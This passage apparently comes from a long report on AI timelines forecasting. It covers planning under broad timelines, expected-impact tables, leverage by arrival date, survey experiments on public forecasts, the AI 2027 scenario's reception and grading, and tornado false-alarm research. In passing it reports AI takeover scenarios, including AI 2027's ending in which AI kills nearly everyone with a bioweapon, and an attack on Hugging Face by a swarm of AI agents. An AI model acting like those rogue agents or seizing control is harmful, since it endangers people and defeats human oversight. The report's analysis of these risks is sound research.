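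The fast project is timeline-robust, since it yields 10 whenever powerful AI arrives. But if the chance of early arrival is 20%, its expected yield is only half that of the slow project. Forecasts stop mattering only if one option is best at every plausible date, and the fast project would have to yield at least 25 to meet that standard. Elmore believes a pause does meet it. Brundage showed that the actions on his list are worth taking whenever powerful AI arrives, but people who have to choose between them may still need a forecast.

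### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord argues in his Forethought essay that people should stop trying to decide whether timelines are short or long, and plan for uncertainty that is unlikely to go away in time. He thinks the uncertainty should be broad because well-informed people from different fields have disagreed for years. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to believe that nearly everyone whose estimate falls outside it is wrong, although those people are often just as well placed to judge.

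The experts are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Ord compares the distributions that Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave in 2023 for when AI will be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The medians differed widely, but the three curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a good deal. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier. Ord's own distribution, for transformative AI, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from three to 100 years away.

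Ord divides Kokotajlo's 2026 probability curve for the arrival of powerful AI, which peaks in 2028 and has its median in 2030, by US presidential term. It gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. A planner who acted as if AI would arrive in the next term, because that is the most likely one, would have about a two in three chance of being wrong. They would be unprotected if AI came early, and if it came late they would have missed the chance to use the extra time.

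Ord expects politicians to misuse this uncertainty in two ways. Some will treat it as permission to believe whichever date they like, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because experts say it might not. Others will wait for the uncertainty to clear up. Ord thinks it will last until the events are upon us, when anyone who has not prepared better responses will have only the bluntest ones left.

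The distribution by presidential term is already out of date. It appears to describe Kokotajlo's forecast from January 2026, when his median for AGI was December 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their medians for AI that matches top human experts about a year and a half earlier. At the end of September, he told a US Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). By November, when Lifland and colleagues shortened their timelines again, Kokotajlo saw over a 50% chance that AI more competent than any human expert would arrive before 2029.

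The next presidential term starts in January 2029, so the largest share of Kokotajlo's probability has moved from the next term to the current one in less than a year. The comparison isn't exact, because in August the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would assume AI progress goes as fast as technically feasible, whereas earlier ones had been unclear about the possibility of a political slowdown. The change is still large enough to matter to somebody choosing which party to cultivate. Ord's median of 2038 also predates the METR report that prompted the November forecasts.

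Kokotajlo's median has moved in both directions. It stood at 2027 from the end of 2022 until January 2025, then drifted to the end of 2030 over the following year. Someone who had designed their work around his median would have had to redesign it several times. This is a good reason to take Ord's advice and spread one's plans over many dates. But the weights on those dates can also change a lot, so someone who follows this advice still has to check the forecasts occasionally.

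Ord uses his own books to show what people can lose by ignoring late dates. When he began writing *The Precipice*, about risks to humanity's survival, he worried that AGI might be too close for the book to matter. It came out in 2020 and brought many people into the field. Afterwards he assumed there was no time for another, until he worked through the numbers. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting planning, finding a publisher, writing and waiting for readers. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. That loss is small compared with the usual gap in value between a person's best idea and their second best.

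The same calculation gives a different result on Kokotajlo's timeline. If AI is more likely than not to arrive before 2029, a book that takes five years keeps less than half its value, so it has to be more than twice as good as the author's best quick project to be worth writing. Ord and Kokotajlo could agree about everything else and still give an author opposite advice. Brundage had asked for realistic examples of different timelines leading to different policies, and this example at least shows them leading to different career choices.

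Ord's other examples of slow projects include founding a research field, building a movement and rising through the ranks of a government. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to start a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant by it. Hundreds of people now work in the field. Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

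He also recommends hedging by giving early dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared if AI arrives soon. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do far too little of this. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may do too much, to the point of betting on early arrival, although he admits it is hard to know what the whole field is working on.

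Planning for late dates also means expecting the world to change. By 2035, in Ord's example, China would have had 13 years to respond to American export controls by building its own chip industry, different companies might lead AI, and high unemployment might have transformed the politics of regulation. He therefore advises people to be less attached to plans that depend on the details of today's world, and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is currently in charge.

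### The median is not a deadline

Elmore has seen people make the simpler mistake of giving up a project that might work because it will not peak until 2029, then spending months looking for a faster one. The faster project is usually worse, since they would probably have chosen it already if it were better. Her example was some PauseAI supporters who thought protests and in-person organising would take too long, and wanted to try to go viral on social media instead. She thought such people were treating the median date as a deadline after which nothing would count. They were also ignoring what a project achieves before its peak.

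We can check by adding up the impact year by year. Suppose the invented forecaster from before, whose median is the end of 2030, gives a 4% chance of arrival in 2031. A campaigner runs a project whose impact will grow from 1 unit in 2027 to 9 units in 2031, when the project ends. Finding a replacement project would take months, so switching would also produce only 1 unit in 2027, but 4 units a year after that. A year's work counts only if AI has not arrived by the end of that year.

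| Year | Chance AI has not arrived by year's end | Growing project | Expected impact | Replacement | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2028 | 70% | 3 | 2.10 | 4 | 2.80 |
| 2029 | 58% | 5 | 2.90 | 4 | 2.32 |
| 2030 | 50% | 7 | 3.50 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 2031 | 46% | 9 | 4.14 | 4 | 1.84 |
| Total | | 25 | 13.54 | 17 | 9.86 |

The growing project's expected impact is more than a third higher than the replacement's, even though its best year comes after the median date. Nearly a third of that impact comes from 2031, which a campaigner with a 2030 deadline would leave out. Even if AI were certain to arrive at the start of 2031, the growing project would have achieved 16 units by then and the replacement 13. With these numbers, the replacement could only have the greater expected impact if the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 were above 75%.

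Some projects achieve nothing until they are finished. If the growing project delivered all 25 units at the end of 2031, its expected impact would be 46% of 25, or 11.5, which is still more than the replacement's. So the deadline can lead people to choose the worse project even when all of the better project's benefit comes after the deadline.

Elmore often hears the same mistake from people seeking career advice, who tell her that a doctorate is obviously ruled out, as if students could do nothing useful before graduating. She answers that doctoral students have some authority, a flexible job and other students to organise, and she spent part of her own time at Harvard organising them. Todd agreed that many people should keep building their skills and organisations into the 2030s, and thought this could make them around ten times more effective. If he is right about the size of the gain,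 waiting would be worthwhile even for someone who saw an 85% chance that it would come too late, because a 15% chance of being ten times as effective averages out to 1.5 times their current effectiveness.

### Where work makes the most difference

The calculations so far have weighted each date by its probability, but not by how much a person's work would achieve if AI arrived then. Someone who thinks AI will probably come late might still plan for early arrival, because their help would matter more in that case. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Mia Taylor use "leverage" to mean how much a person's work would achieve, and compare it across three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

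The usual case for concentrating on the possibility that powerful AI arrives in 2027 is that fewer people would have time to work on the problem, so each person's work would matter more, and that the danger of AI seizing control is probably greater if it arrives suddenly. MacAskill and Taylor accept both points, but say the argument omits how good the future would be if people kept control. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if a good future follows than if, say, a small group uses AI to seize power instead.

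Taylor and MacAskill each assumed that AI itself does not take over, then estimated the chance of a very good future by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding four failures. The table gives Taylor's estimate first in each pair.

| Chance of success | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| No other global catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
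| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| They think well about what matters and can bargain with others | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
| All four | 21% / 4.4% | 27% / 6.8% | 16% / 4.2% |

Taylor and MacAskill both found the future most promising if powerful AI arrives around 2035. If it arrives in 2027, institutions will have had little time to prepare, and a sudden jump in AI ability makes it easier for a few people to seize power. If it arrives in 2045, China is more likely to lead, and both think extreme concentration of power is much likelier under Chinese dominance than American. The 2035 scenario scores about 30% higher than 2027 on Taylor's figures and about 50% higher on MacAskill's. It scores about 60–75% higher than 2045. The published note puts the upper end of that range at 93% because it lists Taylor's total for 2045 as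 14%, although her four estimates multiply to 16%.

The two authors' estimates of the chance of a very good future if AI arrives in 2027 differ by a factor of about five, almost entirely because MacAskill is stricter about what counts as good enough values. They agree much more closely on how the dates compare, which is what the argument depends on. But they warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 first. When they started, they had expected longer timelines to look better, and they hadn't fully appreciated how much a larger role for China would count against longer timelines.

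The practical advice depends on what a person can contribute. Experienced researchers and policymakers can start today. Cutting the risk of takeover by more than 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario would outweigh a cut of 1 point in the 2035 scenario. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that such people could achieve this, and suggest they focus on early arrival. Money is harder to use quickly, because new organisations need time to hire and train people, and it can grow in the meantime. The effective altruism community, from which much of the AI safety field comes, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If its resources kept growing at that rate, they would multiply by between two and six in the eight years between the first two scenarios. Forethought therefore suggests that funders focus on the 2035 scenario.

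Some work to improve the future, such as preventing coups or improving public debate, matters only if AI does not take over. The authors tentatively favour 2045 for people doing this work, because they think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover with more time to prepare.

MacAskill and Taylor deliberately left out how likely each scenario is, and this omission has become more important since January. If a forecaster thinks the 2027 scenario is twice as likely as the 2035 one, that difference outweighs the 2035 future being 50% better. The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 describes roughly the same event as the 2027 scenario, so people who accept the forecast have a reason to favour early dates that MacAskill and Taylor never claimed to address.

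A 2026 summary of the debate on the Effective Altruism Forum included other arguments for favouring early dates. People understand today's AI companies and political leaders better than those of 2040, so they can plan for early arrival with more confidence. Starting with urgent work and switching later is also easier than doing the reverse. One person argued that the urgent work has to happen now in case AI comes early, whereas little would be lost by leaving the long-term work until later if AI comes late.

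This argument is persuasive for work that can wait, such as writing a policy proposal for a future government, but it doesn't apply to work whose steps have to happen in sequence. A student recruited in 2027 can train other people by 2032, and no amount of money spent in 2032 can replace those five years. MacAskill and Taylor give the example of building an AI safety community in China, which they say takes a long time and would matter most if AI arrived late. The case for starting that work now is strongest if AI is not about to arrive, which is a problem for anyone who plans to deal with early dates first.

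Two people with the same timeline may also prioritize different scenarios because one is more pessimistic. Someone who thinks AI will probably go well may see most of the remaining danger in unusually early arrival, when nobody is ready, and conclude that extra effort should go there. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may conclude that the early cases are already lost and that their work can only succeed if AI arrives later.

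The forum summary suggests that staff at leading AI companies and in important government posts should concentrate on very early arrival, and school pupils on later dates, even if they all agree on how likely each date is. A 16-year-old can do little about powerful AI that arrives in 2027, but may be running a laboratory's safety team or a government department if it arrives in 2045.

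## What do public forecasts do to the people who hear them?

Most people who hear a forecast of powerful AI are voters, officials or investors, not people choosing between safety projects. Critics of public forecasts worry that voters may lose interest in the harms AI already causes, that investors may take a short timeline as advice to buy, and that officials may stop listening once a predicted year has passed. The evidence is best on voters, because researchers can show different headlines to thousands of people and compare their answers.

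### Voters and the date

Researchers who study present-day harms, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, often complain that stories about human extinction distract people from those harms. Their complaint resembles the displacement argument, but it is about public concern rather than safety researchers' working hours.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first used 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines, with opening text, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*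 to keep the style the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The later experiments also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a smaller amount in the third that could easily have been chance. Participants generally thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so.

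One result did suggest that reading about existential risks distracts people from immediate harms, but it did not replicate. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the third experiment, which was larger, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

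Seeing five headlines in one survey is weak exposure compared with months of news coverage. Respondents can also rate two worries highly on separate scales, whereas a newspaper has only one front page and a parliament has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI as human, similarly accepts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open how existential-risk stories affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

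UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang compared the effects of different forecast dates, whereas Hoes and Gilardi compared subjects. They gave some of their 2,440 American participants a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, with the date set at 2026, 2030 or 2060. Hearing any of these forecasts made people more concerned about technological unemployment. An earlier date generally made no further difference to that concern, or to support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. UC Merced's press release *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes people as slightly more anxious when the date was closer, but even if that is right, the anxiety did not change their views on policy.

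Perhaps the participants didn't believe the dates. The survey ran in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, and most people who read that transformative AI could arrive by 2026 did not change their minds about when automation would affect them. If they didn't believe it, the experiment measured the effect of hearing an early date, which may be quite different from the effect of believing one. Disbelief may be a common starting point. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, found that people considered transformative developments unlikely, and warned that this might lead policymakers to underinvest in safety.

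The results also weaken Elmore's worry that timelines cause panic, at least among the general public. But an average over 2,440 people could hide a few who were badly frightened, and the newcomers Elmore meets may react differently because they already take the subject seriously. Menon and Zhang used dates for job losses and asked about retraining workers. They might have found a stronger effect with dates for superintelligence or human extinction, or with a question about pausing AI development.

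### *AI 2027* and its title

The best-known public forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes a fictional company called OpenBrain that automates coding in early 2027, then AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing against China, and in 2030 AI kills almost everybody with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer way of building AI and keeps control of it.

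The authors called the scenario their best guess and said their goal was "predictive accuracy". They also said it was one of many possible futures and not a recommendation. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through decisions in an invented crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They planned to give prizes for the best rival scenarios.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), why the forecast was written as a story. He said that critics of a concrete scenario can point to the step they reject, and that general readers find it more pressing than an abstract argument. The authors wrote a second ending partly because they feared that a single one would make them look too certain. Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the scenario to make it more engaging, announced it on his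 blog, Astral Codex Ten, under the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland's own median for AGI was 2031, four years after the date in the title.

By the team's count, almost a million people visited the web page in the first few weeks, and 166,000 watched Patel's interview about it. Millions more later saw the story in the 80,000 Hours video. Lifland said the attention was at about the 90th percentile of his expectations. More people focused on the date than he had expected, which he thought was partly because of the title. On balance he was pleased, because people had learned that powerful AI could come soon and those who entered AI safety through the scenario seemed to have a clearer idea of the danger. But he was disappointed by how little good work had built on it.

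The press had particular trouble with the date. When the team published a new forecasting model at the end of 2025, *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project responded with a list of errors in this article and others. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old most likely year with the new model's central estimate, which is a different measure, so the gap between the two did not show how far the forecast had moved. Several also attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo, although the website labelled them correctly.

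The team accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians prominently. It made Kokotajlo's numbers the default on the site. It had already added a note to the scenario in November 2025, more than seven months after publication, saying that 2027 was a peak and not a median. Readers could reasonably take a page called *AI 2027*, whose stated goal was predictive accuracy, as a prediction about 2027. Lifland mentioned that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work. The scenario's persuasive detail therefore made its date hard to correct.

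The delay was real, though smaller than some headlines suggested. During 2025 Kokotajlo's median drifted later, and Lifland's moved four years later, to 2035. FutureSearch, a company that had contributed its own forecast to the project, saw both men drift towards its more cautious position that year. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes how they "snapped back" early the next year. After the METR report in November, they moved their dates closer still. The press followed again. Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026), for example, ran in *Defense One* under a headline about experts expecting superintelligence, perhaps as soon as the following year. Within ten months, the January headlines had misled anyone who took them as a retraction.

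### How its 2026 compares with the real one

AI Futures Project has graded its own AI 2027 scenario twice. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, with most qualitative predictions on schedule. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, AI that can replace a company's human programmers would arrive in mid-2027.

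| *AI 2027* on 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI makes progress in AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year | About 1.7 times by November, on Lifland and colleagues' reading of the METR report |
| The leading company earns $55 billion a year | Revenue ahead of the scenario |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | A lead of 0–2 months at the start of the year |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | About four months behind in August on one index, which may understate the gap |
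| China's government merges the country's AI projects in the middle of the year | No sign of it by August |
| The leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disloyal staff | In August, Anthropic and OpenAI were still not secure against AI agents |
| The public pays much more attention to AI | No rise by August in the survey the authors had chosen |

A member of the scenario's team made the revenue comparison in a reply to a critic on the blog Second Thoughts. The authors also chose the measures and how to average them. In the February grading, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the pace from around 65% to 75%. The score for how much AI speeds up research was among the lowest, largely because the authors had since decided that AI was less helpful in early 2025 than they had thought when they wrote the scenario.

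The scenario correctly predicted that AI would take over much of the work of building AI, the central development of 2026. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The scenario was less accurate about how governments and the public would react. One reader's rival forecast was more accurate than the scenario in expecting slightly slower progress, worse security, more rogue agents and less "waking up".

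Millions of people heard about one scenario, but its writers had overestimated how much people would care. They consider this their biggest error, though they suspect they picked a poor survey to measure public attention. The result fits Menon and Zhang's finding that news of an early date, on its own, has only a limited effect on the public.

None of this tests the predictions that made the scenario famous, because they are about 2027 and later. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* also predicted AGI by 2027, which is still untested. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of the essay's eight main predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four undecided.

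### What officials did after hearing a forecast

*AI 2027* quickly found readers at the top of the US government, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance did not know, and worried that China would carry on if America stopped. In *AI 2027*, that kind of reasoning leads to the worse of the two endings. Vance may have held this view before reading the scenario, but the exchange shows that an official can accept that AI is moving fast and conclude that the country has to keep up.

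Forecasts were only part of what led US politicians to take further action on AI in September 2026. A researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards superintelligence without dealing properly with the risks. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Could Be at Risk by 2030* (International Business Times, 2026) described this as the latest event to set off demands for Congress to act. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September (The Next Web, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026). One of the three speakers was Ajeya Cotra, whose timeline forecasts Ord had compared with Kokotajlo's. A week later, lawmakers proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new cabinet department for AI (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

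Kokotajlo told senators there was a 50% chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028. He relied at least as much on an incident in which a swarm of roughly a thousand AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face as on this forecast. He argued that automated research would involve swarms hundreds of times larger, and that people might not notice them misbehaving until it was too late. He asked the senators to require much more openness from AI companies. He also wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to cut the share of computing power they use for AI research from around half to about 10%. Greater openness would be useful even if he is wrong about 2028. Cutting research would be a large sacrifice, and the case for doing it now is stronger if his forecast is right.

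The bill with the best prospects that month had little to do with timelines. Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting it, and Cruz said it addressed catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Paul Williams, who runs the Center for Public Enterprise, complained in Common Dreams that the Senate committee in charge of technology had no AI hearings planned for the next four months and was prioritizing college sports.

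Forecasters have evidently gained access to officials, but there is no good evidence in any of these cases that a forecast changed a law. It is also hard to separate the effect of the dates from that of the resignation and the attack. Access is still useful because it lets forecasters say what they want done. In July 2026 the *AI 2027* team used its audience to promote *AI 2040*, a plan to slow research, make laboratories more transparent and spread power among more companies and countries. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, so the year in its title is a goal rather than a forecast.

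### Investors and the race

One of Elmore's readers could not understand why people in AI safety tell the public that timelines are short. The reader argued that an investor who believes the forecast but doesn't care about the danger will put money into AI companies and bring the forecast date closer. Cautious researchers used to keep their estimates private for the same reason.

Ideas about AGI have attracted founders and money before. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He credited him with interesting many people in the subject, helping DeepMind get funding when few investors took AGI seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman enjoys provoking Yudkowsky, so he may have exaggerated. But his account is plausible for the years when AGI companies had nothing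 to sell and investors could judge them only by their arguments.

Since then, investors have had products to judge. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and finds a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT made investors more interested in AI and the rapid development that followed made people more worried about it. In that case, talk and investment would rise together even if neither caused the other.

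The figures for OpenAI fit this explanation. Its annual revenue had reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion in *AI 2027*. Participants in a separate forecasting survey had predicted only about half of the AI companies' combined revenue. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion when the scenario came out to $500 billion that October, but the scenario had companies reaching that figure in June. So investors were more cautious than the scenario predicted, while customers spent slightly more. If the forecast had been driving investment, one might have expected the opposite. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody knows what the valuation would have been without the scenario.

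The scenario also told investors little they had not already heard from the companies. By the time it appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. A researcher who had worried about publishing a paper on AI progress told Elmore's reader that the fear had not come true. Venture capitalists who got excited mostly wanted to fund small companies that build on existing models, since they could not afford a meaningful share of a leading laboratory. The researcher saw no jump in the share price of Nvidia, which makes AI chips. People who sincerely expected AI to become powerful enough to impose a worldwide dictatorship nearly always found the prospect frightening. The researcher admitted that the people who got in touch were not a random sample.

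At least one timeline forecast has clearly attracted money from investors. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund with the same name, and by August 2025 it was managing more than $1.5 billion, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. AI companies receive nothing directly when a fund buys listed shares from other investors, although higher share prices make it easier for them to raise money later. The sum is also small compared with OpenAI's valuation.

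A forecast can also intensify a race without affecting investment, if it persuades a government that a rival is about to win. Vance's answer about China is a better reason for concern than anything in the investment figures. It is also a reason to be careful about what is said alongside a date. An official who hears only that superintelligence may arrive in 2027 might want to build it first, but would have a reason to hesitate if also told that nobody knows how to control it.

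### When the named year passes

In the Forethought essay on broad timelines, Ord warns that academics may name a year hoping people will take it as a median, but most people take it as the date after which they can complain that the event hasn't happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because many people have heard of the AI 2027 scenario and many outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. Others who worry about AI could lose credibility too, including those who never gave a date. If powerful AI doesn't arrive until 2035, they may have little influence left by then.

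It is a serious problem if an audience remembers only the most likely year in a forecast. In lopsided forecasts like Kokotajlo's, that year will probably pass without the event, so even an honest forecaster with good probabilities will usually look wrong to that audience.

Revising his forecasts seems to have done little damage to Kokotajlo's credibility so far. In January, *The Guardian* reported that he had pushed back his forecast for the destruction of humanity, and in September senators invited him to testify about it. But in between, he had moved his forecasts earlier again, and AI agents had attacked a real company. He might have been received less well if neither had happened.

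Weather warnings provide better data, because forecasters issue thousands of them and researchers can count the casualties that follow. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared parts of the United States using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, when roughly three in four warnings were false alarms. All else being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. This is probably because people who have sheltered for nothing are slower to shelter again.

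False alarms do lead to more deaths, because people trust later warnings less. They lose only some of their trust, since they kept responding to a weather service that was wrong most of the time. Simmons and Sutter also found that the harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit from earlier warnings, so the service could not save lives just by warning more readily or by waiting until it was surer.

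Missed events also damage trust. For *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Ripberger and colleagues surveyed people in a tornado-prone region. Those who thought the warning system was inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. Experts who privately expect a disaster but keep quiet to protect their reputations may therefore lose their reputations anyway if the disaster happens.

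AI forecasts differ from tornado warnings in ways that could make a missed date either more or less harmful than a false tornado alarm. A tornado warning comes from one official source and expires within the hour, and people can easily see whether it was right. AI dates come from dozens of people who disagree, and a missed one may only mean that the event is a few years off. That should make people more forgiving. But residents of Oklahoma know that tornadoes exist, and they will hear another warning next spring. Many people doubt that superintelligence is possible, and a missed date may confirm their doubts. People also have no habit of responding to AI forecasts, because they have never had to protect themselves from a superintelligence.

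Suppose a public warning about 2027 does 10 units of good if powerful AI arrives by the end of that year, because people will be readier, and 2 units of harm to credibility if it doesn't. For someone who puts the chance of arrival at 20%, the expected benefit is 2 units and the expected harm is 80% of 2, or 1.6, so the warning is just worth giving. If a missed date did 3 units of harm, the expected harm would be 2.4 and it would be better to say nothing. This calculation treats silence as harmless, which Ripberger and colleagues give some reason to doubt. It also assumes that a warning does no good if AI arrives after the date given, but a law passed because people feared 2027 will probably still help if powerful AI arrives in 2029. If experts mention only 2035 and AI arrives in 2027, it will be too late to have such a law ready.

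Instead of naming a year or staying silent, forecasters can give a probability. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), people decided whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. They followed the advice less when false alarms were very common, but making false alarms slightly rarer hardly helped. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast helped more, and people followed the advice more often and made better decisions. Participants could learn what a probability meant by making the same decision night after night, which nobody will be able to do with superintelligence. Even so, people who hear "a one in five chance by the end of 2027" have reason both to prepare and not to be surprised if nothing happens by then.

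In his Senate testimony, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI companies would automate their research by the end of 2028. If they haven't by then, that alone wouldn't show his forecast was wrong, just as a coin landing tails doesn't show that the odds weren't even. But only people who remember the 50% as well as the year will accept that defence.

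## Why plan for an AI event before it happens?

A good forecast tells people how likely an event is, but they still have to decide what to do if it happens. Planning for surprise means making that decision in advance, for dramatic events whose date and exact form nobody knows. The argument for it has four steps:

1. AI keeps surprising people who follow it closely.
2. A shock can open a policy window, which usually closes quickly.
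3. While the window is open, officials have little time to develop new ideas, so they rely on proposals and people they already know.
4. The quality of the response therefore depends largely on what people did before the shock.

Someone who expects AGI in 2045 can accept every step of this argument, because a serious AI incident could happen long before AGI arrives. Timelines still affect how much preparation is worthwhile, since a plan for something unlikely this decade will probably be out of date before anyone needs it.

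### How often AI surprises experts

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with the first 38 outcomes. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to results that AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
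|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants were cautious about some technologies but too optimistic about others. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

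More recent forecasts have sometimes been much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Forecasters missed by much more on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* judged the 2025 forecasts about right on benchmarks overall, but too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

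When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle environment in it, but the leading AI models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

Mathematics moved even further ahead of expectations. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Spread evenly over 15 years, 60% is about 4% a year. In November 2026, about a year after the panel's forecast, AI helped prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analysis posted on LessWrong that December, 32 of the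 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

Forecasters had at least considered the possibility, so the timing surprised people more than the achievement did. On Metaculus, 230 people answered a question by the user isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, and in late 2025 they put the chance at 38%. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), was about an AI working independently and publishing in a journal. The median answer was December 2035, though only 17 people answered.

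Better forecasting would not remove the need for a plan, because even an excellent forecaster should expect surprises. Suppose someone tracks ten unrelated measures of AI and correctly gives each a 10% chance of a big jump this year. The chance that none of them jumps is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so at least one should jump in roughly two years out of three.

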